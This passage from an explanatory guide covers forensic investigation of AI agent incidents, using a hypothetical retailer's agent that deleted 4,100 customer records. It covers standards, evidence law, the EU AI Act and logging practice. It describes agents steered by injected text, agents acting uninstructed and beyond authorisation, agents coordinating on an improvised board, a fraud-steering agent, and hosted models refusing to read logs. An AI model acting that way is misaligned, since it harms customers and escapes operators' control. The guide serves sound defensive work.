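4. Require a record identifier and an exact quotation for each finding.
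5. Let the model decline. It should have separate answers for "the record shows that there was none" and "the records supplied don't settle this".
6. Use an ordinary program to check that each cited record exists, contains the quotation and predates the action it is supposed to explain.
7. Have a person check every finding that the conclusions depend on, and a random sample of the rest, against the original records.

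Suppose the retailer's delete command selects customers whose last order was before 6 October 2025, and its harness makes the agent label its inputs. The results might look like this:

| Question | Model's answer | Check | What the investigator can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the agent received the notice before the deletion? | Yes, in the result of call tc-116 | A program finds the exact text there, two calls before the deletion | Yes |
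| Did the agent cite the ticket as its basis? | Yes, as "in-2" | No table links "in-2" to a record | Unresolved |
| Does the command apply the notice's condition? | Yes | The two share no wording, so a person compares them | Yes, in the reviewer's judgement |
| Did the agent send any other delete commands? | No | The transcript has only one, but the database log hasn't arrived | Unresolved |

The third row shows the limit of automatic checks. A program can match an account number, but it can't tell that "idle for more than a year" and a date in a command mean the same thing. Begimher and colleagues tried using another model to judge such matches when scoring their benchmark, but went back to a fixed text-matching formula, partly because human reviewers often disagreed with the model's judgements.

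These checks catch unsupported claims much better than they catch omissions, since a finding the model never made has no citation to check. The reviewer should also sample the records the model set aside. If it set aside 10,000 and a random sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, then at 95% confidence the rest could still include up to about 100 that matter. A sample that size is likely to reveal that the model skipped a whole category of evidence, but it will probably miss a single decisive message. To find such a message, the investigator can run a plain text search of every record for the account numbers, file names and identifiers already known to matter.

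## What do forensic standards and the law require, and what do they leave out?

If the retailer's customers sue or a regulator asks questions, the findings have to satisfy outsiders, who will want to know whether the investigator followed a recognised method. Most recognised methods are older than AI agents, so investigators have to work out how to apply them to agents.

### What each standard requires

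NIST's forensic guide, SP 800-86, dates from 2006. It describes a four-phase process and gives separate advice on files, operating systems, network traffic and applications. An agent's transcript is an application record, so the guide covers it in principle, but the guide gives no advice on prompts or model versions.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish four standards that together cover a whole investigation:

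- ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) deals with identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving evidence. Another examiner should be able to audit the work and, where possible, repeat it. The standard accepts that nobody can repeat a capture of a computer's memory and asks for a reliable procedure instead.
- ISO/IEC 27041 (2015) asks investigators to show that each method suits its purpose, by writing down what the method has to achieve and testing it against that.
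- ISO/IEC 27042 (2015) deals with analysis and interpretation. It treats a team as proficient if its results match those of another competent team.
- ISO/IEC 27043 (2015) describes the process from preparation to closing the case, including tasks that run throughout, such as getting authorisation and keeping the chain of custody.

SWGDE, the US working group on digital evidence, treats mistakes in forensic tools as mostly systematic, because a program with a bug misreads the same file the same way every time. A single error rate can therefore mislead. SWGDE recommends testing tools, verifying results, training examiners and having colleagues review the work.

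NIST's SP 800-61 covers the wider job of responding to security incidents. Revision 3, from 2025, recommends that organisations find an incident's root cause and protect the integrity of the incident data and the records of their investigation. According to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, it is meant for every organisation's response team and doesn't assume that defenders use AI.

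NIST is considering additions to its guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, and harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. NIST plans separate guidance for each.

The retailer's investigator couldn't choose between these categories at the start. The deletion belongs in the first if the pasted notice steered the agent, and in the second if the agent misread the complaint. The planned guidance on malfunctions will focus on national security and public safety, so it may be of little use to a shop that lost its customer list.

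The table sets the general rules against the main difficulties of an agent case:

| Difficulty | General rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence with no fixed medium | Capture short-lived data first, by a reliable procedure | What to do if the harness never stored the context window |
| Evidence held by a provider | List every source, including those that others own | What the provider must keep and hand over |
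| Methods whose results vary | Show that the method suits its purpose | Which test cases to use, and how much variation is acceptable |
| Examiner competence | Use people with relevant training and experience | What an examiner of agent transcripts has to know |
| No agreed format | Document the evidence so that others can check it | How to record a tool call or a compaction so that another laboratory's software can read it |

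### Are technology-neutral standards enough?

There is a good case for leaving the standards unchanged, because the duties they describe, such as documenting each step, apply to transcripts as well as disks. A standard that named today's harnesses and log formats would probably soon be out of date. OpenTelemetry, for example, has renamed attributes.

This view holds up well for the first two difficulties in the table. The rule about short-lived data works whenever the data exists to be captured. If the harness never stored the context window, the fault lies in the logging, and no collection standard can fix that afterwards. NIST's 2006 guide already warned that some evidence would belong to other companies. Investigators lack a right to see that evidence, and only a contract or the law can give them one.

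Validation is harder. ISO/IEC 27041 doesn't require identical output on every run, so an investigator could specify that a language model must find at least 95 of 100 planted delete calls, then test whether it does. SWGDE's doubts about error rates don't apply to language models. A model may misread a transcript on one run and read it correctly on the next, so a court needs to know its error rate. Two laboratories could also follow ISO/IEC 27041 but use tests of very different difficulty, and nobody could compare their results.

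The view is weakest on competence and format. Checking one team's results against another's requires a second team that knows how a harness assembles context, and both teams must read the same evidence. If each team's software converts the transcript into its own format, a disagreement might come from the conversion.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the traditional models should be extended for AI rather than replaced. That seems right. The general duties can stay as they are, but laboratories need shared test cases and a shared format written specifically for agents.

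### How access limits the conclusions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one such extension, a process model that classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. In a white-box investigation, the investigator has the AI model's weights, training data and development records. In a grey-box investigation, they have the prompts, logs, tool calls and configuration, but not the model itself. In a black-box investigation, they have only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

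For each level, the model describes what an investigator can collect, preserve, analyse and report. The paper illustrates it with an invented case in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | Poisoned training examples are linked to the steering | High |
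| Financial firm | Grey-box | A suspicious document in the agent's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could be in the model or its input | Low |

The regulator has no access to the provider's model, so it has to study a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original. There is no accepted way to calculate how far findings about a surrogate apply to the original. Confidence in the regulator's findings is low for that reason, and also because the provider has updated the original since the incident.

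Nobody has tested the model on a collection of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". An invented case can show how the model works but not whether it leads investigators to correct conclusions.

Access to the model matters most for explaining why an agent acted, and much less for establishing what it did. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face couldn't examine the model behind the attack, but its own server logs were strong evidence of which systems the agents had reached. The provider of the retailer's model has the weights, but without the database log it can't confirm that 4,100 records disappeared.

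White-box findings can also be less certain than the "high" label suggests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce in large models. They also accept that real access is often mixed. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had the agents' raw reasoning but couldn't run the model. An investigator should therefore attach a confidence level and supporting records to each finding, and use the access level mainly to explain what is missing.

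### Which US evidence rules matter?

In US federal courts, a party that offers a record must first authenticate it. The threshold under Rule 901(a) is low. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the record is what the party claims. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party meet this threshold by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result.

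Rule 902 allows written certificates in place of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic process produces accurate records. Rule 902(14) covers copies, which an examiner usually certifies by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

Authentication doesn't establish reliability. Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the other side can still argue that information certified under Rule 902(13) is wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an October 2025 memo in which the committee's reporter criticised Rule 901(b)(9) for confusing authentication with reliability. The reporter also cautioned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

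Expert evidence has a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party offering it must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. The expert used reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to some AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman's committee fears that a party could otherwise avoid those requirements by calling a technician who "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works.

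The proposal has stalled. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee revised the text in May 2026, after the public comments, but didn't send it forward. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

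LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls Rule 707 redundant because the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Critics raise the same objection to new forensic standards. The objection holds when an expert testifies, but it doesn't address the committee's concern about cases with no expert, which the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association say are already occurring.

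The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system produced its output reliably. Courts would also consider, as investigators of agents do, which records the system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

### One transcript in court

Suppose a customer sues the retailer in federal court over the lost records, and the retailer offers an exported transcript. If an engineer certifies how the harness records sessions and the investigator certifies that the export matches the original file, the transcript will probably pass authentication. The customer can still argue that the record is unreliable if the harness left out a tool call.

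What else the retailer needs depends on what it wants to prove:

| Evidence | What the retailer wants to prove | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| The delete call | The agent sent this command | Authentication |
| The pasted notice | The agent had received this text | Authentication |
| The agent's later explanation | Why it deleted the records | Reliability, with no clear rule if no expert testifies |
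| 40 reruns of the session | The notice makes the deletion more likely | Rule 702 |
| A language model's summary of the transcript | What happened in the session | Rule 702 if an expert relies on it |

The hearsay rule restricts the use of people's out-of-court statements as evidence that those statements are true. The rule doesn't block the notice, because the retailer is offering it only to prove that the agent received the text, not that the text was accurate. Furman thinks hearsay rules probably don't apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a machine. If so, the rule wouldn't keep out the agent's explanation, but that wouldn't make the explanation more believable.

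Rule 707 might not cover the delete call even if it took effect. An AI system produced the call, but the retailer would offer it as a record of an action, not as an expert opinion. The law professor Andrea Roth has suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording would cover the summary but not the delete call.

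The reruns need the most preparation. The investigator would have to defend the number of runs, the neutral text used for comparison, and the definition of a harmful deletion. If the provider had replaced the model since the incident, the customer's lawyer could argue that the reruns tested a different system and that the results therefore fail the fourth requirement of Rule 702.

The customer might also claim that someone used AI to forge the transcript. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims. The customer would first have to present some evidence of forgery, and the retailer would then have to show that the transcript is more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes.

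### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the US evidence rules because it requires some companies to create records before anything goes wrong. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

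In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The dates in the amended *Article 113*, as reproduced by Holistic AI, lead to this timetable:

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
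| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers, for logs they control | The same two dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

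The table marks Article 73 "on paper" because the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the article itself. On a plain reading, the reporting duty has little practical effect until those rules apply. Older systems may be exempt for longer, because a provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Agents change often, so companies may argue over whether a new model or set of tools counts as a significant change.

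*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and let companies monitor the system. The Act lists specific log contents, such as the times of each use, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't explicitly require an agent's logs to include prompts, tool arguments or the context window, so a company might comply and still leave an investigator unable to explain an agent's decision.

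A serious incident, under the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

- Death or serious harm to someone's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, or two if the incident involves disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. The provider can send an incomplete report first, which matters for agents because establishing why one acted may take months. Reports usually go to national authorities, but the EU's AI Office receives them in some cases where one company makes both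 the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

*Article 73*, on the European Commission's website, also requires the provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article doesn't require the provider to wait for permission.

Suppose that in 2028 the retailer uses an agent it built to screen job applications, and the agent unlawfully rejects older applicants. The retailer counts as the provider, even though another company owns the model. If an engineer wants to rewrite the agent's standing instructions to see whether the rejections stop, the retailer must inform the authorities first. Testing a copy would leave the original unaltered. The article doesn't address urgent changes made only to stop the harm, so the safest course is to suspend the agent, copy its records and tell the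 authorities before fixing it.

The support agent's deletion of 4,100 records wouldn't trigger Article 73 even after 2027, because answering customers' tickets isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. If the records concern people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation is more relevant. It treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

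Even for the hiring agent, the six-month rule might not preserve the model provider's copy of the prompts. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers only logs under the control of the high-risk system's provider, which here is the retailer. The model provider could still delete its logs after 30 days. However, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the retailer needs to comply, and the retailer could use that agreement to ask for longer retention.

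## How should an organisation prepare before an incident?

A contract for longer retention helps only if the retailer signs it before the provider deletes the logs. Most other evidence also depends on earlier choices, such as whether anyone switched on the database's audit log. Forensic readiness means making those choices before an incident, so that usable evidence exists when someone needs it. Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004), the standard account, defines its aims as getting the most use out of digital evidence and keeping down the cost of investigating.

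The lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their incident plans to cover AI. Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, similarly writes in an abstract for a May workshop at NIST (2026) that companies are deploying AI faster than they are updating their plans. Hengesbaugh suggests starting from a response framework by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

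### Rowlingson's ten steps

Rowlingson wrote for companies worried about fraud, hacking and misconduct by staff. His steps still work as a checklist, but most need some change for agents:

| Step | Change for agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the situations in which the business will need evidence | Include harm with no attacker |
| 2. Identify the sources of evidence | Add the harness, the sandbox and the model provider |
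| 3. Decide what to collect | Add what the model read before it acted |
| 4. Set up a secure and lawful way to collect it | Be able to suspend a harness and copy its memory |
| 5. Write a policy for storing and handling it | Allow for far more personal text |
| 6. Aim monitoring at major incidents | Watch for harmful use of valid access |
| 7. Decide when to start a formal investigation | Don't wait for signs of a break-in |
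| 8. Train staff | Teach them not to restart or question the agent first |
| 9. Document the case and its impact | Include the rival explanations |
| 10. Get legal review | Include the provider's contract |

Steps 3 and 7 change the most. In 2004 a company could mostly choose among logs its software already wrote, but an agent's context window may never be written to disk unless someone configures the harness to save it.

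For step 7, the retailer needs a trigger based on what an agent did, because a deletion under a valid account doesn't look like a breach. The retailer could automatically preserve the records of any session that deletes more than 20 customers. This threshold is below the agent's limit of 50 per command, so it would have caught the deletions of 20 October. It can be this low because preserving a session's records doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

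### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI, and sorts the practices into five stages:

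| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Test the monitors and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the harm and stop the agents causing it |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment works, and improve it, before restarting agents |
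| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Publish what others can learn from |

Practice 5 covers evidence, but several other practices affect how much evidence will be available. Under practice 1, companies should route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which gives investigators a record that the harness didn't write. Under practice 2, they should have a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly because OpenAI happened to contact Hugging Face as a customer.

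Two of the technical controls can destroy evidence. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes it harder for agents to leave things behind for one another. But a sandbox's files then disappear when the task ends, unless the platform copies them first. The agencies also want companies to be able to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly. Terminating the harness erases its memory, so an automatic rule should suspend the harness instead whenever that would stop the harm.

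The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and a footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The retailer's deletion of 4,100 records might therefore be a control incident if the agent misread the complaint, but not if it followed the pasted notice. On the first afternoon, nobody could know which had happened, so a company should start saving evidence before it classifies an incident. It should do the same for what the agencies call near-misses.

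The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, so a retailer with a support agent has to decide for itself whether they apply. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clear, the retailer can't assume that its provider will save anything for it.

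Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because a company attacked by someone else's agent can use a reporting channel only if the agent's operator has set one up and the company knows whose agent it was. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, it knew neither who operated the agent nor which model it used. Potential victims therefore have to keep complete logs of their own, as they would to prepare for any intruder.

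### What the May 2026 guidance says about logging

Companies that only use agents may get more from earlier guidance, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Canadian edition is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The retailer's service account, which could delete any customer, would go against this advice.

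The guidance treats poor records as a risk in their own right. Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026) summarises accountability risks as logs that are hard to parse and decisions that are hard to audit. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding back any request to delete logs. These measures protect existing records, but they don't help if the harness never recorded the text that the agent read.

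The newsletter TinyFish highlights another part of the guidance, which puts reversibility ahead of efficiency. Reversible actions also often leave better evidence. If the retailer's database marked customers as deleted and removed them a month later, the retailer could restore all 4,100 during that month, and each row would still show when the deletion happened and under which account.

### A minimum capture list

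A company can save a great deal and still be unable to answer a basic question. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, boils down CISA's advice to US federal agencies to whether they can actually use their logs when an attack comes. For an agent, it makes sense to start from the questions and save what each one needs:

| Question | Record | Details that people tend to omit |
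|---|---|---|
| What could the model read when it chose the action? | The assembled context, or a way to rebuild it | The order of the parts, and any compaction |
| What did the agent try to do, and what came back? | Tool calls and results | Exact arguments, refusals and timeouts |
| Which system made the choice? | Model and harness versions | The model name in the provider's reply, settings, standing instructions |
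| What was the agent able to do? | Permissions | The account's rights on that day, not today's |
| Did a person agree to it? | Approvals | What the approver saw on the screen |
| Where did outside text come from? | Retrieved content | The text as received, with its source and time |
| For whom was the agent acting? | Delegated identity | Both the user and the agent, in the affected system's own log |

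Logs can easily omit what a person saw when approving an action. Suppose the harness had shown an employee a request to approve "Remove duplicate accounts", and the underlying command selected 4,100 customers. If the log contained only "approved by D. Hale, 14:02", Hale would look responsible for a deletion that the request didn't describe.

Retrieved content needs its own entry even if the company saves the whole context, because the context often doesn't show where the text came from and compaction may remove the text.

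The retailer should also send the records to a store that neither the agent nor the harness can edit. If it has time for only two changes this month, it should turn on the database's audit log and stop the harness from deleting its own logs after a day.

### How much storage does it take?

Companies sometimes reject full recording as too expensive. Suppose an agent calls its model 200 times a day, with 40,000 tokens of context each time. At about four bytes per token, each context takes up 160 KB:

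200 × 160 KB = 32 MB per agent per day

32 MB × 1,000 agents × 180 days = 5.76 TB

Most of this is repetition, because every call sends the standing instructions and the earlier messages again. If each call adds only 2,000 new tokens, or 8 KB, and the company stores the rest once, the total is about one-twentieth as large:

200 × 8 KB × 1,000 agents × 180 days = 288 GB

To rebuild a context from stored pieces, an investigator has to know which pieces went into each call and in what order. The harness can save this as an ordered list of hashes for each call. With 50 pieces per call and 32 bytes per hash, the lists for all 36 million calls add about 58 GB. The harness should also save one hash of the complete request. If the rebuilt text produces the same hash, the reconstruction is exact, whereas investigators usually have only an approximation.

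If each piece is stored only once and the standing instructions go missing, every context that included them is incomplete, so the company should keep a second copy of widely shared pieces.

At two cents per gigabyte a month, the full version would cost about $115 a month and the compact one about $7. Monitoring platforms may charge much more than plain storage, and agents that handle images produce far more data. Even so, a company running 1,000 agents can afford to keep their records. The contents of the records are a better reason than cost to keep less.

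### Privacy, secrets and a new target

The support agent's records contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a specific purpose for keeping personal data and has to delete the data when that purpose no longer requires it. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but the possibility of needing a record one day is a poor argument for keeping every conversation for years. The records can also serve as surveillance of the employees who work with the agent.

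Agents also handle passwords and access tokens, which end up in tool calls and results. Software can remove many of these before storage, but it tends to miss encoded ones, as Hugging Face's first search of its recovered logs did.

The archive is also a new target. An intruder who reached it would get six months of support conversations, some containing working credentials.

Tiered retention limits how much is there to steal. The retailer might use periods like these:

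| Records | How long |
|---|---|
| Full text of contexts, retrieved content and tool results | 60 days |
| Tool names, times, versions, permissions, approvals, identities and hashes | 1 year |
| Everything from a session with a high-risk action | 1 year |
| Everything under a legal hold | Until the hold ends |

Keeping the text for 60 days would have been enough to investigate the deletion that nobody noticed until day 34. The rule for high-risk actions covers harms that take longer to discover. It should depend on what the agent did, such as deleting records or changing permissions, rather than on whether a classifier flagged the session. No set of retention periods covers every case, though. If a harm that the rules didn't anticipate is discovered on day 61, the text will already be gone.

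Encryption protects the archive if someone steals the disks or a backup. It also keeps old records from an intruder who takes over the agent's machine, provided the harness holds only a public key, which can encrypt records but not decrypt them, and a separate team holds the private key. The intruder could still add records. The team has to test the private key from time to time, because losing it would make the evidence permanently unreadable.

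The harness can replace each secret, such as a password, with a code computed from the secret and a separate key. The same secret always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that two sessions used the same secret without learning what it was.

Access logging records who opened which session and why. It discourages casual browsing and helps the company find out what an insider read, but only afterwards.

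These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so how much a company records should depend on what the agent can do. If an agent can delete customer records or send payments, the company should keep the full text for at least as long as it usually takes to notice a mistake. For an agent that only drafts replies for a person to edit, a week may be plenty.

### Who can pause an agent?

Someone on duty needs the authority and technical access to pause an agent without asking anyone. An agent that deletes 50 records every two seconds will delete 15,000 during a ten-minute wait for a manager. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at agents using an improvised message board and advised that the run could continue. A written list of conditions for pausing might have led to a different decision, because staff would not have had to judge the board's importance on the spot.

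Under the October practices, senior executives should take part in decisions about pausing and restarting, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The retailer would do better to separate the two decisions. The person on duty can pause at once, and an executive can decide whether to restart once investigators have reported what they found and whether they have finished copying the evidence.

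The retailer should also be able to suspend a single session, tool or credential, and should practise doing each. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that a company which can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Staff will also hesitate to press a button that stops all customer support.

### Contracts, an analysis model and outside help

The retailer's contract with the provider should name someone who can stop deletion at any hour and specify how quickly that person will do so. It should also list what the provider will hand over, including the request as the model received it and the exact model version, and specify whether the provider will run agreed tests on a model before retiring it. If the retailer uses the model through another company's cloud, it needs these terms from whichever company holds the logs.

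A small customer may not get any of this from a large provider, but it can still save every request and reply through its own proxy. It then keeps its copies even if the provider soon deletes its own. The proxy can't record instructions the provider adds or reasoning the provider withholds.

Investigators will probably need a language model to read the records, and the retailer should choose one before an incident. Hugging Face found during its own incident that hosted models refused to read its logs. The model should preferably come from a different developer than the agent's, and the retailer should test it on old transcripts containing planted deletions and a harmless planted instruction. It also helps to run an open-weight model on the retailer's own machines, because then nobody can update it between the test and the incident.

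An organisation also needs to agree terms with outside investigators beforehand. Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for one dataset at a time, and OpenAI set the dates of their inquiry. A better agreement would give investigators read-only access to search the records themselves, let them extend the period if the evidence warrants it, and specify what they may publish. Choosing the investigators is harder. Johnson reports criticism that AI companies rely on a few small research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident-response firms. Few firms are likely to be skilled in both incident response and reading agent transcripts, so the retailer could hire a conventional firm and add someone who can read the transcripts.

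### An exercise with five causes

A tabletop exercise takes staff through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute version in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. That tests people's judgement. To test the records as well, the retailer has to make its staff work with the evidence its systems really keep:

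1. A facilitator stages the same harmful deletion five times on a test copy of the database, once for each rival explanation: a user's request, a misreading, the agent's own initiative, injected text and an outsider with the credential. A script replaces the model, so that the agent does what each case requires.
2. The facilitator waits 34 days, while the normal deletion schedules run.
3. The team gets an hour for each case, in random order. It can use only the records it manages to retrieve. The facilitator plays the model provider and answers as the real contract would allow.
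4. For each case, the team writes down which explanations it can rule out and which record does so. It may answer "undecided".
5. The facilitator reveals the causes and counts the right, wrong and undecided answers.

The retailer's first attempt might go like this:

| Staged cause | What the team found | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The employee's message, with a matching copy in the chat system | Right |
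| Misreading | The complaint and the exact delete command | Right |
| Agent's initiative | No copy of the memory files from that day | Undecided |
| Injected text | A link to a ticket that the customer had since edited | Wrong: the team blamed the agent's initiative |
| Outsider with the credential | A database log without connection addresses, and a gap in the transcript | Undecided |

To settle the questions the team left undecided, the retailer needs dated copies of the memory files and connection addresses in the database log. The wrong answer is more urgent to address, because the edited ticket looked complete and the team had no reason to doubt it. The retailer can address it by saving the ticket's text as the agent received it, which would take a few kilobytes per session. It should then stage the case again with different details and a team that hasn't seen the answer.
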